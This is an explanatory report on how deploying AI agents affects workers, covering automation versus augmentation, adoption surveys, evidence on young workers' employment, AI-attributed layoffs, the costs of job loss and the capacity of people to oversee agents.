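# Workforce effects of deploying AI agents: job displacement, deskilling and the capacity for human oversight

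## AI agents at work and the three concerns they raise

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and with limited human direction. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as search engines, company databases, email and the command line. Employers now give agents work that people used to do, such as repairing software, answering customers and searching company records, and ask some staff to supervise the agents. Critics fear that workers will lose jobs without help finding new ones, that people will lose or never gain the skills the work requires, and that too few people will then be able to supervise the agents.

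### From instruction to finished action

Definitions of an AI agent differ in how much independence they require. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026), counts only systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola et al., 2026) allows for "varying degrees of independence". The second definition fits practice better, since an employer can often choose how frequently the same agent must stop and wait for a person.

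Earlier AI systems at work mostly produced a single output, such as a prediction or a risk score, and the person in charge had to judge whether it was right. A chatbot also gives one answer per question, but that answer may be a long text or a piece of code with no single correct version to compare it with. An agent takes a series of actions that nobody specified in advance. For that reason, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that testing before release cannot cover everything an agent might do, and that somebody has to watch it while it runs.

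An invented but ordinary software fix shows the difference. A company that sells train tickets online sometimes refunds customers one cent too little when they cancel part of a booking. Its older automation is a script that compares refunds with bookings every night and emails a list of mismatches. The script only follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. With a chatbot, the programmer could paste in the faulty code and get a suggested correction, but would still have to install, test and release it. With an agent, the programmer gives it access to the company's code and types "find out why partial refunds are sometimes a cent short, and fix it".

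The agent searches the code for the refund calculation, finds that the program rounds too early, and writes a plan. This is the programmer's first chance to step in. The plan might have to change because the accounting department relies on the old rounding for its monthly reports, and no file in the code mentions this. The agent then edits files and runs commands. Depending on its settings, it pauses before some of these steps and shows an approval prompt, which lets the programmer allow or refuse the action. The programmer can also stop the run and take over.

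The agent then runs the tests, small programs that check whether the refund calculation gives the expected numbers. If a test fails, the agent revises its work and tries again, possibly many times with nobody watching. The programmer can look at the results and check whether the tests cover the case that originally went wrong, which is worth doing if the agent also wrote the tests. Finally, the agent submits the change with a summary of what it did. In many companies, a second programmer then reads the change before it goes into the product, a step known as code review. The company can still restore the old version after release, but by then it may have paid some refunds in the wrong amount.

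A person can step in at the planning stage, at approval prompts, during testing, at code review and, with some difficulty, after release. People may not use these chances well. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to take the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do, and passing tests as a sign that the code is correct. An employer can also remove most of these chances by letting the agent run without approval prompts and release small changes that no one has read.

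### Automation, augmentation and exposure

That choice determines whether the refund repair is automation or augmentation. Automation means that an AI system does a task without the worker, while augmentation means that it helps a worker who still does or directs the task. If the programmer corrects the plan, answers the prompts and reads the result, the agent has augmented the programmer's work. If the company connects the agent to its complaints inbox and lets it repair small faults and release the fixes by itself, the company has automated that task. The agent may be the same product in both cases, because the terms describe how the work on each task is arranged. One job can easily include both automated and augmented tasks.

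US businesses mostly report using AI to augment work. The Census Bureau added detailed questions about AI to its regular business survey between November 2025 and February 2026, and about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly a tenth of those it approached. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of the firms that use AI use it only to augment tasks. The share rises to 91% when it includes firms that also use AI to replace or create tasks. Of the firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. These figures cover AI of every kind, not just agents, and rely on employers' own descriptions. A manager may well call something augmentation that the worker would describe differently. Still, given the size of the sample, full automation is unlikely to have been the usual pattern last winter.

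Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. People often misread it as a forecast of job losses. Suppose the programmer at the ticket company has ten tasks of equal weight. An agent could do or speed up seven of them, including finding faults, writing corrections, writing tests and updating the documentation. The other three are deciding which faults matter most, settling the rounding rule with the accountants, and answering for the system when it breaks down. The job's exposure is 70%, and would be the same if the company had never bought an agent.

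Suppose the company buys an agent, and a repair that took six hours of the programmer's time now takes two. The total hours it needs also depend on how many repairs it wants. If it wants the same number as before, it needs a third of the hours, and a programmer may lose their job. If it has a backlog of faults and now wants three times as many repairs, it needs the same number of hours as before. The three unexposed tasks need a person in either case, and there may be more of them to do as the number of changes grows.

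Some of the saved time also goes into checking. The consulting firm Bain surveyed 293 senior technology leaders in April 2026 and found that developers finish about 21% more tasks with AI tools, while review time rises by about 91%, as reported in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

Forecasts based on exposure to AI predict a range of outcomes for jobs. OpenAI, which sells AI agents, sorted about 152 million US jobs by exposure. Rike and Buchanan report that it placed 18% at high risk of automation in the short term and 24% in a group that employers could reorganize, with possible job losses. Another 12% could grow, and 46% would change little. These figures are the company's judgments about what may happen and don't measure how many people have already lost jobs.

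### How widely employers use AI and agents

According to the Census Bureau's latest figure, 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes these figures from a tracker that the bank Goldman Sachs published at the start of December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is already above 60%. The overall share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), so growth has been fairly quick. Figures from before November 2025 are not directly comparable, because the Bureau then asked about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

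A count of businesses gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with thirty thousand. Large firms have adopted AI sooner, and firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56.2% of employment, according to Federal Reserve tables cited by the trade publication TechInformed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter and that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Workers also use AI tools that their employer never formally adopted. For both reasons, surveys of workers give higher numbers than surveys of firms, even though both are correct.

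In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of respondents to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, an ongoing survey of US employees, said they use AI at work at least a few times a year. Only 32% use it a few times a week or more, and 16% use it daily. Daily use is 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and ranges from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries Gallup tracks.

Even these figures can overstate how much people use AI, because a person who asks a chatbot to polish one email counts as a user. The GenAI Adoption Tracker, which draws on a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64, also estimates hours of use. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the tracker's results for May 2026: 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs, but that use took up only 6.3% of all working hours. British figures look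 similar. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, but only a tenth of those used it extensively.

None of these surveys separates agents from chatbots. The best available figure for agents past the pilot stage comes from the McKinsey survey, in which respondents say whether their organization is not using agents, experimenting with them, piloting them or "scaling" them. In May and June 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%. Most of this use is narrow. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the results by function: 12% of all respondents report scaling agents in information technology,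 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

The McKinsey figures are less trustworthy than the Census Bureau's. They come from an online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, each answering for one employer, and more than a third worked for very large organizations. Respondents also judged for themselves whether their employer was "scaling" agents, which may mean using them in a single department. A large minority of big companies probably have agents in regular use somewhere, with smaller companies well behind. The survey did not measure how much of the work agents now do in those companies.

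### Three concerns and the link between them

The first concern is displacement without transition support. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of openings for a job, because a machine now does the work. Transition support is notice, pay, retraining or other help that carries a person to new work or income. Employers have so far reported few AI-related staff cuts, but *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year before.

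The second concern is loss of skill, which can affect people who keep their jobs. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. For example, a programmer who has not traced a fault by hand for two years gets slower at it. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill at all because a machine does the work through which beginners learned it. Both can happen even when agents assist workers rather than replace them. La Malfa and colleagues had a language model write 8,356 scenarios of what might go wrong when agents are used for particular job tasks, and added 233 real incidents and failures. The erosion of workers' abilities accounted for 21.3% of the combined set, mostly in scenarios where the agent was helping a worker. Workers who read a sample found the scenarios plausible. However, nearly all of them are imagined, so the percentage indicates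 a risk to watch for but does not measure how often it occurs.

The third concern is weakened oversight. Human oversight means monitoring an automated system and correcting, overriding or stopping it when needed. At the ticket company, the programmer does this with the plan and the prompts, and the second programmer does it at code review. People may keep these roles but become less able to perform them because they lack knowledge, attention or time.

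The three concerns are linked, because the people who lose jobs, practice or training may be the people employers need to supervise the agents. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it fails. She called this an irony of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues now apply it to agents. Job loss and missed training extend the problem from one operator to the whole supply of operators. The second programmer at the ticket company can spot a bad rounding rule at code review because she spent her first years at work fixing faults like it. If the agent now makes those repairs, she gets less practice, and the company may not hire a beginner who would learn from them. When she leaves, or the company decides it can manage without her, it may have nobody left who can tell whether the agent's next change is right.

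## Displacement: when an agent replaces a worker, and how often it has happened

An agent can displace workers even when nobody is dismissed. Suppose the ticket company has ten people answering customers and gives an agent the questions about refunds. If the company dismisses four of them, that is displacement. It is also displacement if the company keeps all ten but stops replacing those who leave, because people who would have applied for the openings lose that chance. If the company keeps all ten, goes on hiring, and has its staff spend their time on harder complaints, the job's tasks have changed but nobody has been displaced, although this change can lead to displacement later.

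Some layoffs look like displacement even though no agent takes over the work. For example, a company whose ticket sales have fallen might dismiss four people to save money, while its chief executive tells investors that AI made the cut possible. Newspapers will count those dismissals as AI layoffs.

Each of these events appears in a different kind of record. Dismissals appear in layoff announcements and unemployment claims, missing openings only in hiring records, and changed tasks mostly in surveys. A count of layoffs therefore misses much of the displacement, and it also includes some cuts that AI had little to do with.

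### How cheaper work can cost jobs or create them

Many economists approach the question with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In the model, making a product takes a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Moving a task from people to machines has a displacement effect, because each unit of the product then needs less labor. It also has a productivity effect. If the product gets cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings on other things, which raises demand for workers to do the tasks that machines still can't. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, as computers did with programming. Whether employment rises or falls depends on the relative sizes of these three effects.

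A hypothetical bookkeeping firm whose only cost is labor shows how the first two work against each other. The firm prepares 1,000 sets of accounts a year. Each set takes ten hours at $40 an hour, so it costs $400. The firm then buys an agent that does four of those ten hours' work for $40 per set. Each set now costs $240 for six hours of labor plus $40 for the agent, or $280, which is 30% less than before. In this example, competition forces the firm to pass the whole saving on to its customers.

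The number of jobs depends on how many more sets of accounts customers want at the lower price. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, sales are multiplied by 0.7^(−ε). Each set of accounts needs 0.6 times as much labor as before, so total employment is multiplied by 0.6 × 0.7^(−ε).

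| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Sets of accounts sold | Total hours of labor | Change from 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,195 | 7,171 | −28% |
| 1 | 1,429 | 8,571 | −14% |
| 2 | 2,041 | 12,245 | +22% |

Employment stays level when the elasticity of demand is about 1.43. Bookkeeping probably belongs near the top of the table, since a shop needs one set of annual accounts whatever they cost. Software may belong further down, at least for companies with a long backlog of bugs they want to fix.

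The effect on hours also depends on the agent's price. If the agent cost $152 per set instead of $40, the accounts would be only 2% cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 2, hours would then fall by 38%, because such a small price cut would create little extra demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for technologies that are good enough to replace people but don't make anything much cheaper. A mediocre agent can therefore be worse for employment than an excellent one that takes over the same tasks.

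New tasks also affect total hours. Suppose a worker spends an hour checking the agent's work on each set of accounts, which brings labor to seven hours and the cost to $320. With an elasticity of 0.5, total hours fall by 22% instead of 28%. With an elasticity of 2, they rise by only 9% instead of 22%, because checking makes the accounts more expensive and customers buy fewer. A new service that customers want for its own sake, such as a monthly cash forecast, would add hours in both cases.

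Growing employment at firms that adopt AI is weak evidence that jobs across the whole trade are safe. If only one bookkeeping firm has an agent, it can undercut its rivals and win many of their customers, so its staff may grow while theirs shrinks. Once every firm has an agent, sales depend on how much bookkeeping all customers together want.

### Young workers in US payroll records

The model does not predict whether employment will rise or fall, so answering that question requires data. The most detailed US evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the firms that appear in ADP's records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Its sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month and includes each person's age, pay and occupation. Job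 titles were missing for about 30% of the sample, and the researchers filled in what they could from the same worker's other records.

They ranked occupations by exposure using ratings from 2024, generated by the language model GPT-4, of how susceptible each task in an occupation is to automation by language models. They then sorted the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

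The study found no widespread displacement among workers overall. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% up to June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment of young workers in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would be at 110% of its 2022 level. It is at 89%, which is 19% lower than that, and headlines quote the 19% figure. Older workers show no comparable gap.

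The 19% is a gap between two groups, and it is larger than the fall in employment in either. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a restaurant job widens the gap twice, by being absent from the exposed group and by joining the other. Employment of all workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell by only about 2%.

Most of the gap comes from employers not filling jobs, rather than from dismissals. Workers have been leaving or losing their jobs less often since 2022, and for young people the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. However, the rate at which firms hired young people fell further in the exposed occupations. This form of displacement may matter later because people who never get a first job in an occupation cannot become experts in it. It seems to affect the number of jobs more than pay, since base salaries followed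 similar trends at all levels of exposure. But base salaries exclude bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed occupations.

The strongest hint that AI plays a part comes from how people use it. The AI company Anthropic publishes an index of conversations with its model Claude, sorted by work task and by whether the user hands the task over (automation) or works on it with the model (augmentation). Brynjolfsson and colleagues included both kinds of use, along with total use, in one statistical comparison of occupations. For workers aged 22 to 25, one standard deviation more automation (a fairly typical difference between occupations) was associated with about 10% lower employment growth. This link weakened steadily with age. Augmentation had no clear link with young workers' employment, but was associated with about 2% higher employment growth for workers aged 41 to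 49.

That is the pattern we would expect if AI replaced beginners and helped experienced staff. But the index covers only users of one company's model, and the main results rely on conversations from the consumer app in early 2025, before agents were common at work. The link between automation and falling youth employment remained, at about 8%, with later editions of the index. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) proposes a measure that combines the two approaches, using both what a language model could do in theory and what people actually use it for.

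The gap has grown since the first version of the study in August 2025, but by less than the headlines suggest. Early releases reported a relative decline of 13%, then 16%, from a regression that compared workers within the same firm so that one employer's bad year would not distort the result. The 19% figure comes from a simpler comparison without that adjustment. By that measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by about four percentage points in eleven months.

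The stricter comparison has become less certain. In the first release, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 11% relative to the least exposed fifth within the same firm. After the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations, the same method gave a fall of about 5%, which could easily be chance. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at about 12%. The basic divergence is therefore fairly solid, but it is less clear how much of it occurs within individual firms.

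### Interest rates, overhiring and other explanations

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms hire less when borrowing costs more. Some economists think this explains the trouble young workers are having. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by adjusting their estimates for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates and the other factors. The table shows the change in young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed fifth, for firms with continuous records since 2018.

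| Adjustment | Relative change, ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three together | −8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the result. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction jobs, mostly have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. The researchers acknowledge that it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work in 2022.

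Another explanation, that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, can account for only part of the decline. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. The pattern also holds when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, the focus of most discussion of overhiring. Firms could have cut too far while correcting, but that alone would not explain a decline lasting more than three years.

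Hiring has also been slow across the economy. In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, Ryan Nunn, research director of the Budget Lab at Yale, describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market. Nunn notes that hiring in finance and insurance has softened as those industries adopted AI, but it has softened elsewhere too. Such a market hurts beginners most, because they need to find a job while older workers only need to keep theirs. It may hurt beginners in exposed occupations more than other beginners, since many of those jobs require a degree and people enter them later. The payroll researchers reply that they find a similar divergence in jobs that need no degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. A weak market alone should not produce that pattern.

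Education is the most serious difficulty. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate in half, and with all three adjustments it is no longer distinguishable from zero. The education adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because language models are good at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. But the unadjusted estimate may also include effects unrelated to AI, since the pandemic disrupted this age group's schooling and employers may have become less keen on new graduates for other reasons. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

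Researchers disagree about whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, who used online career profiles and job postings, found that the link mostly disappears once they account for remote work, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, the link with AI grew stronger and the one with remote work faded. Since the methods were nearly the same, the difference probably comes from the data.

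The payroll sample contains more large firms and more exposed occupations than the country as a whole. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey with figures up to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers is about 2 percentage points, against 13 in the payroll data for the same period. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations growing faster. Part of that may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. A Census Bureau working paper that used administrative records found a similar pattern by age and industry.

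Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revision, that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. That seems right. Fewer young people are starting office jobs exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible reason for some of the decline, but the 19% is not an estimate of jobs lost to AI.

### Studies that find small effects or none

If AI were the cause, firms that use it should have cut back on young workers more than firms that don't. Nobody can check this with ADP's records because they are anonymous, but researchers can with Denmark's. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, customer support specialists and teachers. Their latest round, in late 2024, reached 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers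 to official records of pay and hours, then compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not, before and after the chatbots arrived.

Two years after the release of ChatGPT, they found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The two groups of workplaces hired and lost staff at similar rates.

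The Danish result is the best reason to doubt that AI explains the American gap, but it does not rule it out. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so the comparison workplaces also had some AI use. A firm may also stop hiring beginners before it adopts AI, because it expects to need fewer of them. The records end in December 2024 and cover only chatbots. An agent that completes a whole repair could have a different effect from a chatbot that suggests one, and no study of comparable quality has yet followed firms that use agents.

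The content of jobs did change in Denmark. About 17% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks as a result where employers promoted the tools, compared with about 8% where employers did not. Some of these tasks involved checking what the chatbot produced or fitting it into the firm's routines. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, often into better-paid work, though too few did so to affect the average. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, the new-task effect appeared well before any loss of jobs.

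Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, instead measure how the mix of occupations across the whole US labor market has shifted since November 2022. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they reason that the share of people in the most threatened jobs should shrink if AI were automating jobs on a large scale. They found broad stability over the first 33 months. A 2026 update reached much the same conclusion, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The update found that occupations were growing and declining at a similar pace to earlier transitions, such as the spread of computers in the 1980s, though slightly faster in the first months. It also found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment.

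This fits the payroll study better than it may seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and in 2022 about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11% fall in that group's employment equals about 0.6% of all employment at most. That would hardly show up in a measure of the whole labor market, even if AI had caused all of it.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

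Layoff announcements make the effect look larger. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *AI-related job cuts resurge in November* (Alexis, 2026) reports that employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, more than 16 times as many as in October. Cuts attributed to AI from January to November totaled 142,393, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023, when the firm began tracking it as a separate reason.

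Employers announced 692,510 job cuts through November, 41% fewer than a year earlier, even though cuts attributed to AI rose (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). AI's share of the total rose from about 5% to about 21%, partly because cuts for other reasons became rarer. Cuts by government, for example, fell by 92%.

A few announcements can account for much of a month's job cuts. Makers of consumer products accounted for 16,807 of November's cuts, up from 2,304 a year before, and Ohio had the most of any state. Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, announced that month that it would automate more of its product supply and employ 20% to 30% fewer people in that part of the business by 2030. That plan probably explains much of the increase. Most of those people have not lost their jobs yet, and since product supply includes factories and warehouses, some may be replaced by robots rather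 than AI agents.

November's list also covered more industries than earlier ones. The year's best-known cases had been technology companies such as Block, Snap and Atlassian. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says that insurers and consumer goods manufacturers now cite AI too, and connect it to long-term plans for organizing work. Employers still blamed more of the month's cuts on the economy (about a third) than on AI (28%).

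An employer's stated reason for layoffs is weak evidence of the real one. Investors would rather hear that a company is getting value out of AI than that its sales are falling, which is why Cappelli, one of the experts CFO Brew interviewed, calls some of the announcements spin. Zhao, another of them, thinks that in many of the layoffs a company cuts staff on one product to pay for AI work on another. In that case people have, in a sense, lost their jobs because of AI, but no agent has taken over their work. When a company names AI as one factor among several, as Block, Snap and Atlassian did, outsiders can't tell how many of the jobs would have been cut anyway.

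The count can also be too low. A company worried about its reputation may describe an AI layoff as a restructuring, and a company can stop hiring without announcing it. If the payroll study is right that the change has come mostly through reduced hiring, layoff counts miss most of it. A study of unemployment claims in California, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found tentative signs that college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI were also losing them more often.

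A credible announcement would be specific. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, October 2026) reports advice from Challenger's firm and the labor-data company Lightcast that a plan has to name the work that AI changes. An outsider could then check whether the company still handles as much of that work as before, whether an agent does it, and whether it has refilled the posts.

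### Employers that hired people back

In a few cases, employers reversed the cuts. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The employees' union disputed this before the country's workplace tribunal, arguing that calls were increasing. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologized, and conceded that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs. The affected staff could choose to stay.

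In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna, which had largely stopped hiring, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again. Klarna kept the assistant and offered the new workers flexible, remote arrangements. Many of its earlier agents had worked for outside contractors, so the new jobs were not simply the old ones restored.

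Both companies had replaced people who talk to customers, and customers complain when the replacement is poor. Mistakes in back-office work can take longer to notice, so companies may reverse those replacements later or not at all.

It is hard to know how common such reversals are. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, reports that 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI, according to the research firm Forrester. Forrester also expects employers to reverse half of all layoffs they attributed to AI, mostly without saying so. The first figure is self-reported and the second is a forecast, so neither measures how many people were rehired. Forrester expects the jobs to return abroad or at much lower pay. If it is right, many of the people dismissed will remain worse off even after their employer reverses the layoffs.

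## Displacement without transition: the costs of job loss and the case for support

A transition is the move from a lost job to other work. It has four parts: warning before the income stops, money to live on while searching, a realistic route to other work, and a new job with similar pay and standing. Displacement is "without transition" to the extent that these are missing. People often have some but not others. For example, a manager who gets a year's severance pay may still end up in a junior job.

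### Who gets a transition

Suppose an insurance company assigns its routine car claims to an AI agent and dismisses a claims handler of fourteen years with six weeks' notice. She then receives unemployment insurance. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that this replaces only part of a worker's wages, and only for a time. She may also lose her family's health insurance. The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) notes that Americans who keep a former employer's health plan have to pay the employer's share as well as their own. The claims handler's prospects of finding other work are uncertain, because other insurers may be buying similar agents.

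If the same company stops hiring trainees, a graduate who would have joined as one gets no layoff notice and has no past wages on which to claim unemployment insurance. Warning him would require public information about shrinking occupations, early enough for him to choose a different course. Such cases are common. Like the payroll study, the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* traces the decline in young workers' employment mainly to fewer of them starting work. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

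A freelancer who writes the insurer's customer leaflets gets even less warning. The orders stop, and it may take her several months to realize they aren't coming back. She gets no severance pay and usually no unemployment insurance, which US states mostly restrict to employees.

All three have lost work to an agent, but existing help is designed for the claims handler. Official statistics have the same bias. The main US survey of long-tenured displaced workers counts only employees who had held their job for at least three years (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026*, 2026). From 2023 to 2025, 3.3 million people lost such jobs, for any reason. Of these, 66% were working again in January 2026, 18% were unemployed and 16% had left the workforce. Some had been out of work for only a few weeks, so more will have found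 jobs since.

People who find new jobs often earn less than they did before. Of the people in that survey who lost full-time jobs and found new ones, only about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% two years earlier, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*. They can also lose status. Black Enterprise (2026) describes a technology worker, Scott, who lost a senior manager's job in 2023, searched for two years and then took a six-month contract as a technician. A survey would count him as re-employed. The article doesn't attribute his job loss to AI.

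### What long-serving workers lose

To measure the cost of losing a job, researchers have to estimate what the person would have earned by keeping it. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) used Pennsylvania wage records from 1974 to 1986 to follow people who left an employer between 1980 and 1986 after at least six years there. They estimated each person's expected earnings from their own earlier pay and the pay of similar workers who kept their jobs, then measured the loss as the gap between expected and actual earnings.

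A simple comparison would be misleading if companies dismissed their least productive staff, who might have earned less anyway. The researchers therefore focused on employers whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30%, since a company making cuts that deep also loses good workers. Six years after leaving these employers, workers still earned about 25% less than expected, and the 1993 journal version gives the same figure. Their pay had started falling about three years before they left. The earnings of people who left healthier companies recovered within three to five years, though many of them had probably quit by choice.

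Losses varied greatly by industry, which matters for office work.

| Former industry | Annual earnings loss five years after leaving |
|---|---|
| Primary metals | $11,200 |
| Transport, communication and utilities | $9,060 |
| Motor vehicles; wholesale and retail trade | About $6,500 |
| Machinery | $4,420 |
| Finance and services | $2,530 |

The median worker in the study had earned about $23,000 a year, so the finance and services loss is roughly 11% of typical pay. That figure is probably a better guide to the claims handler's prospects than the 25% average. Finding a new job in the same line of work might not fully protect her, since workers outside manufacturing who stayed in the same narrow industry still lost about 18%. Western Pennsylvania was in a deep slump at the time, but Jacobson and colleagues estimate that losses would have been only 30% smaller if the whole state had done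 as well as Philadelphia.

Timing also matters. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or younger who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. They added up each year's loss over twenty years, discounting later losses by 5% a year because money counts for less the longer one waits for it. If L(s) is the loss in year s, the total is the sum of L(s) / 1.05^(s−1), so a $10,000 loss in the tenth year counts as about $6,400.

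Workers who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6% lost a total of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, and those who lost them when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years. In the first year, men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39% less than expected, compared with 25% less for those who lost them in better times. Losses for women were also large and lasting.

Job loss can also harm health and families. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched the records of Pennsylvania men to death records and found higher mortality among those who had lost long-held jobs. Davis and von Wachter also cite research linking displacement to poorer school results for the workers' children. But they acknowledge that many job losses, perhaps most, cause little hardship. Their figures apply to people who had worked for one employer for years.

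The claims handler fits that description, except that an insurer replacing a single department may be profitable and growing, so her dismissal would not count as part of a mass layoff. She might recover fairly quickly if her employer is the only insurer using an agent, but if every insurer uses one, the whole occupation shrinks and her situation is closer to the Pennsylvania metalworker's.

New graduates have no previous wage to lose, but studies have found that people who start work in a recession earn less for years afterward. Huckfeldt (2022), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, connects this finding with the losses of displaced workers. Huckfeldt's explanation is that employers in skilled occupations demand more of applicants during recessions. An AI agent that does beginners' tasks could have a similar effect, although no one has yet measured it over a career.

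### Places that recovered and workers who did not

From the 1990s until about 2010, Chinese imports undercut many American factories, in what economists call the China shock. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) compared local areas by how exposed their industries were to this competition. In 2019, the hardest-hit areas still had lower employment rates than they would have had without the shock. Extra government payments had replaced only about a sixth of the income these areas lost from other sources.

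Most of the extra money came from Social Security and Medicare, which people generally receive by retiring or showing they are medically unable to work. Public money therefore mostly helped people leave work rather than move to other work.

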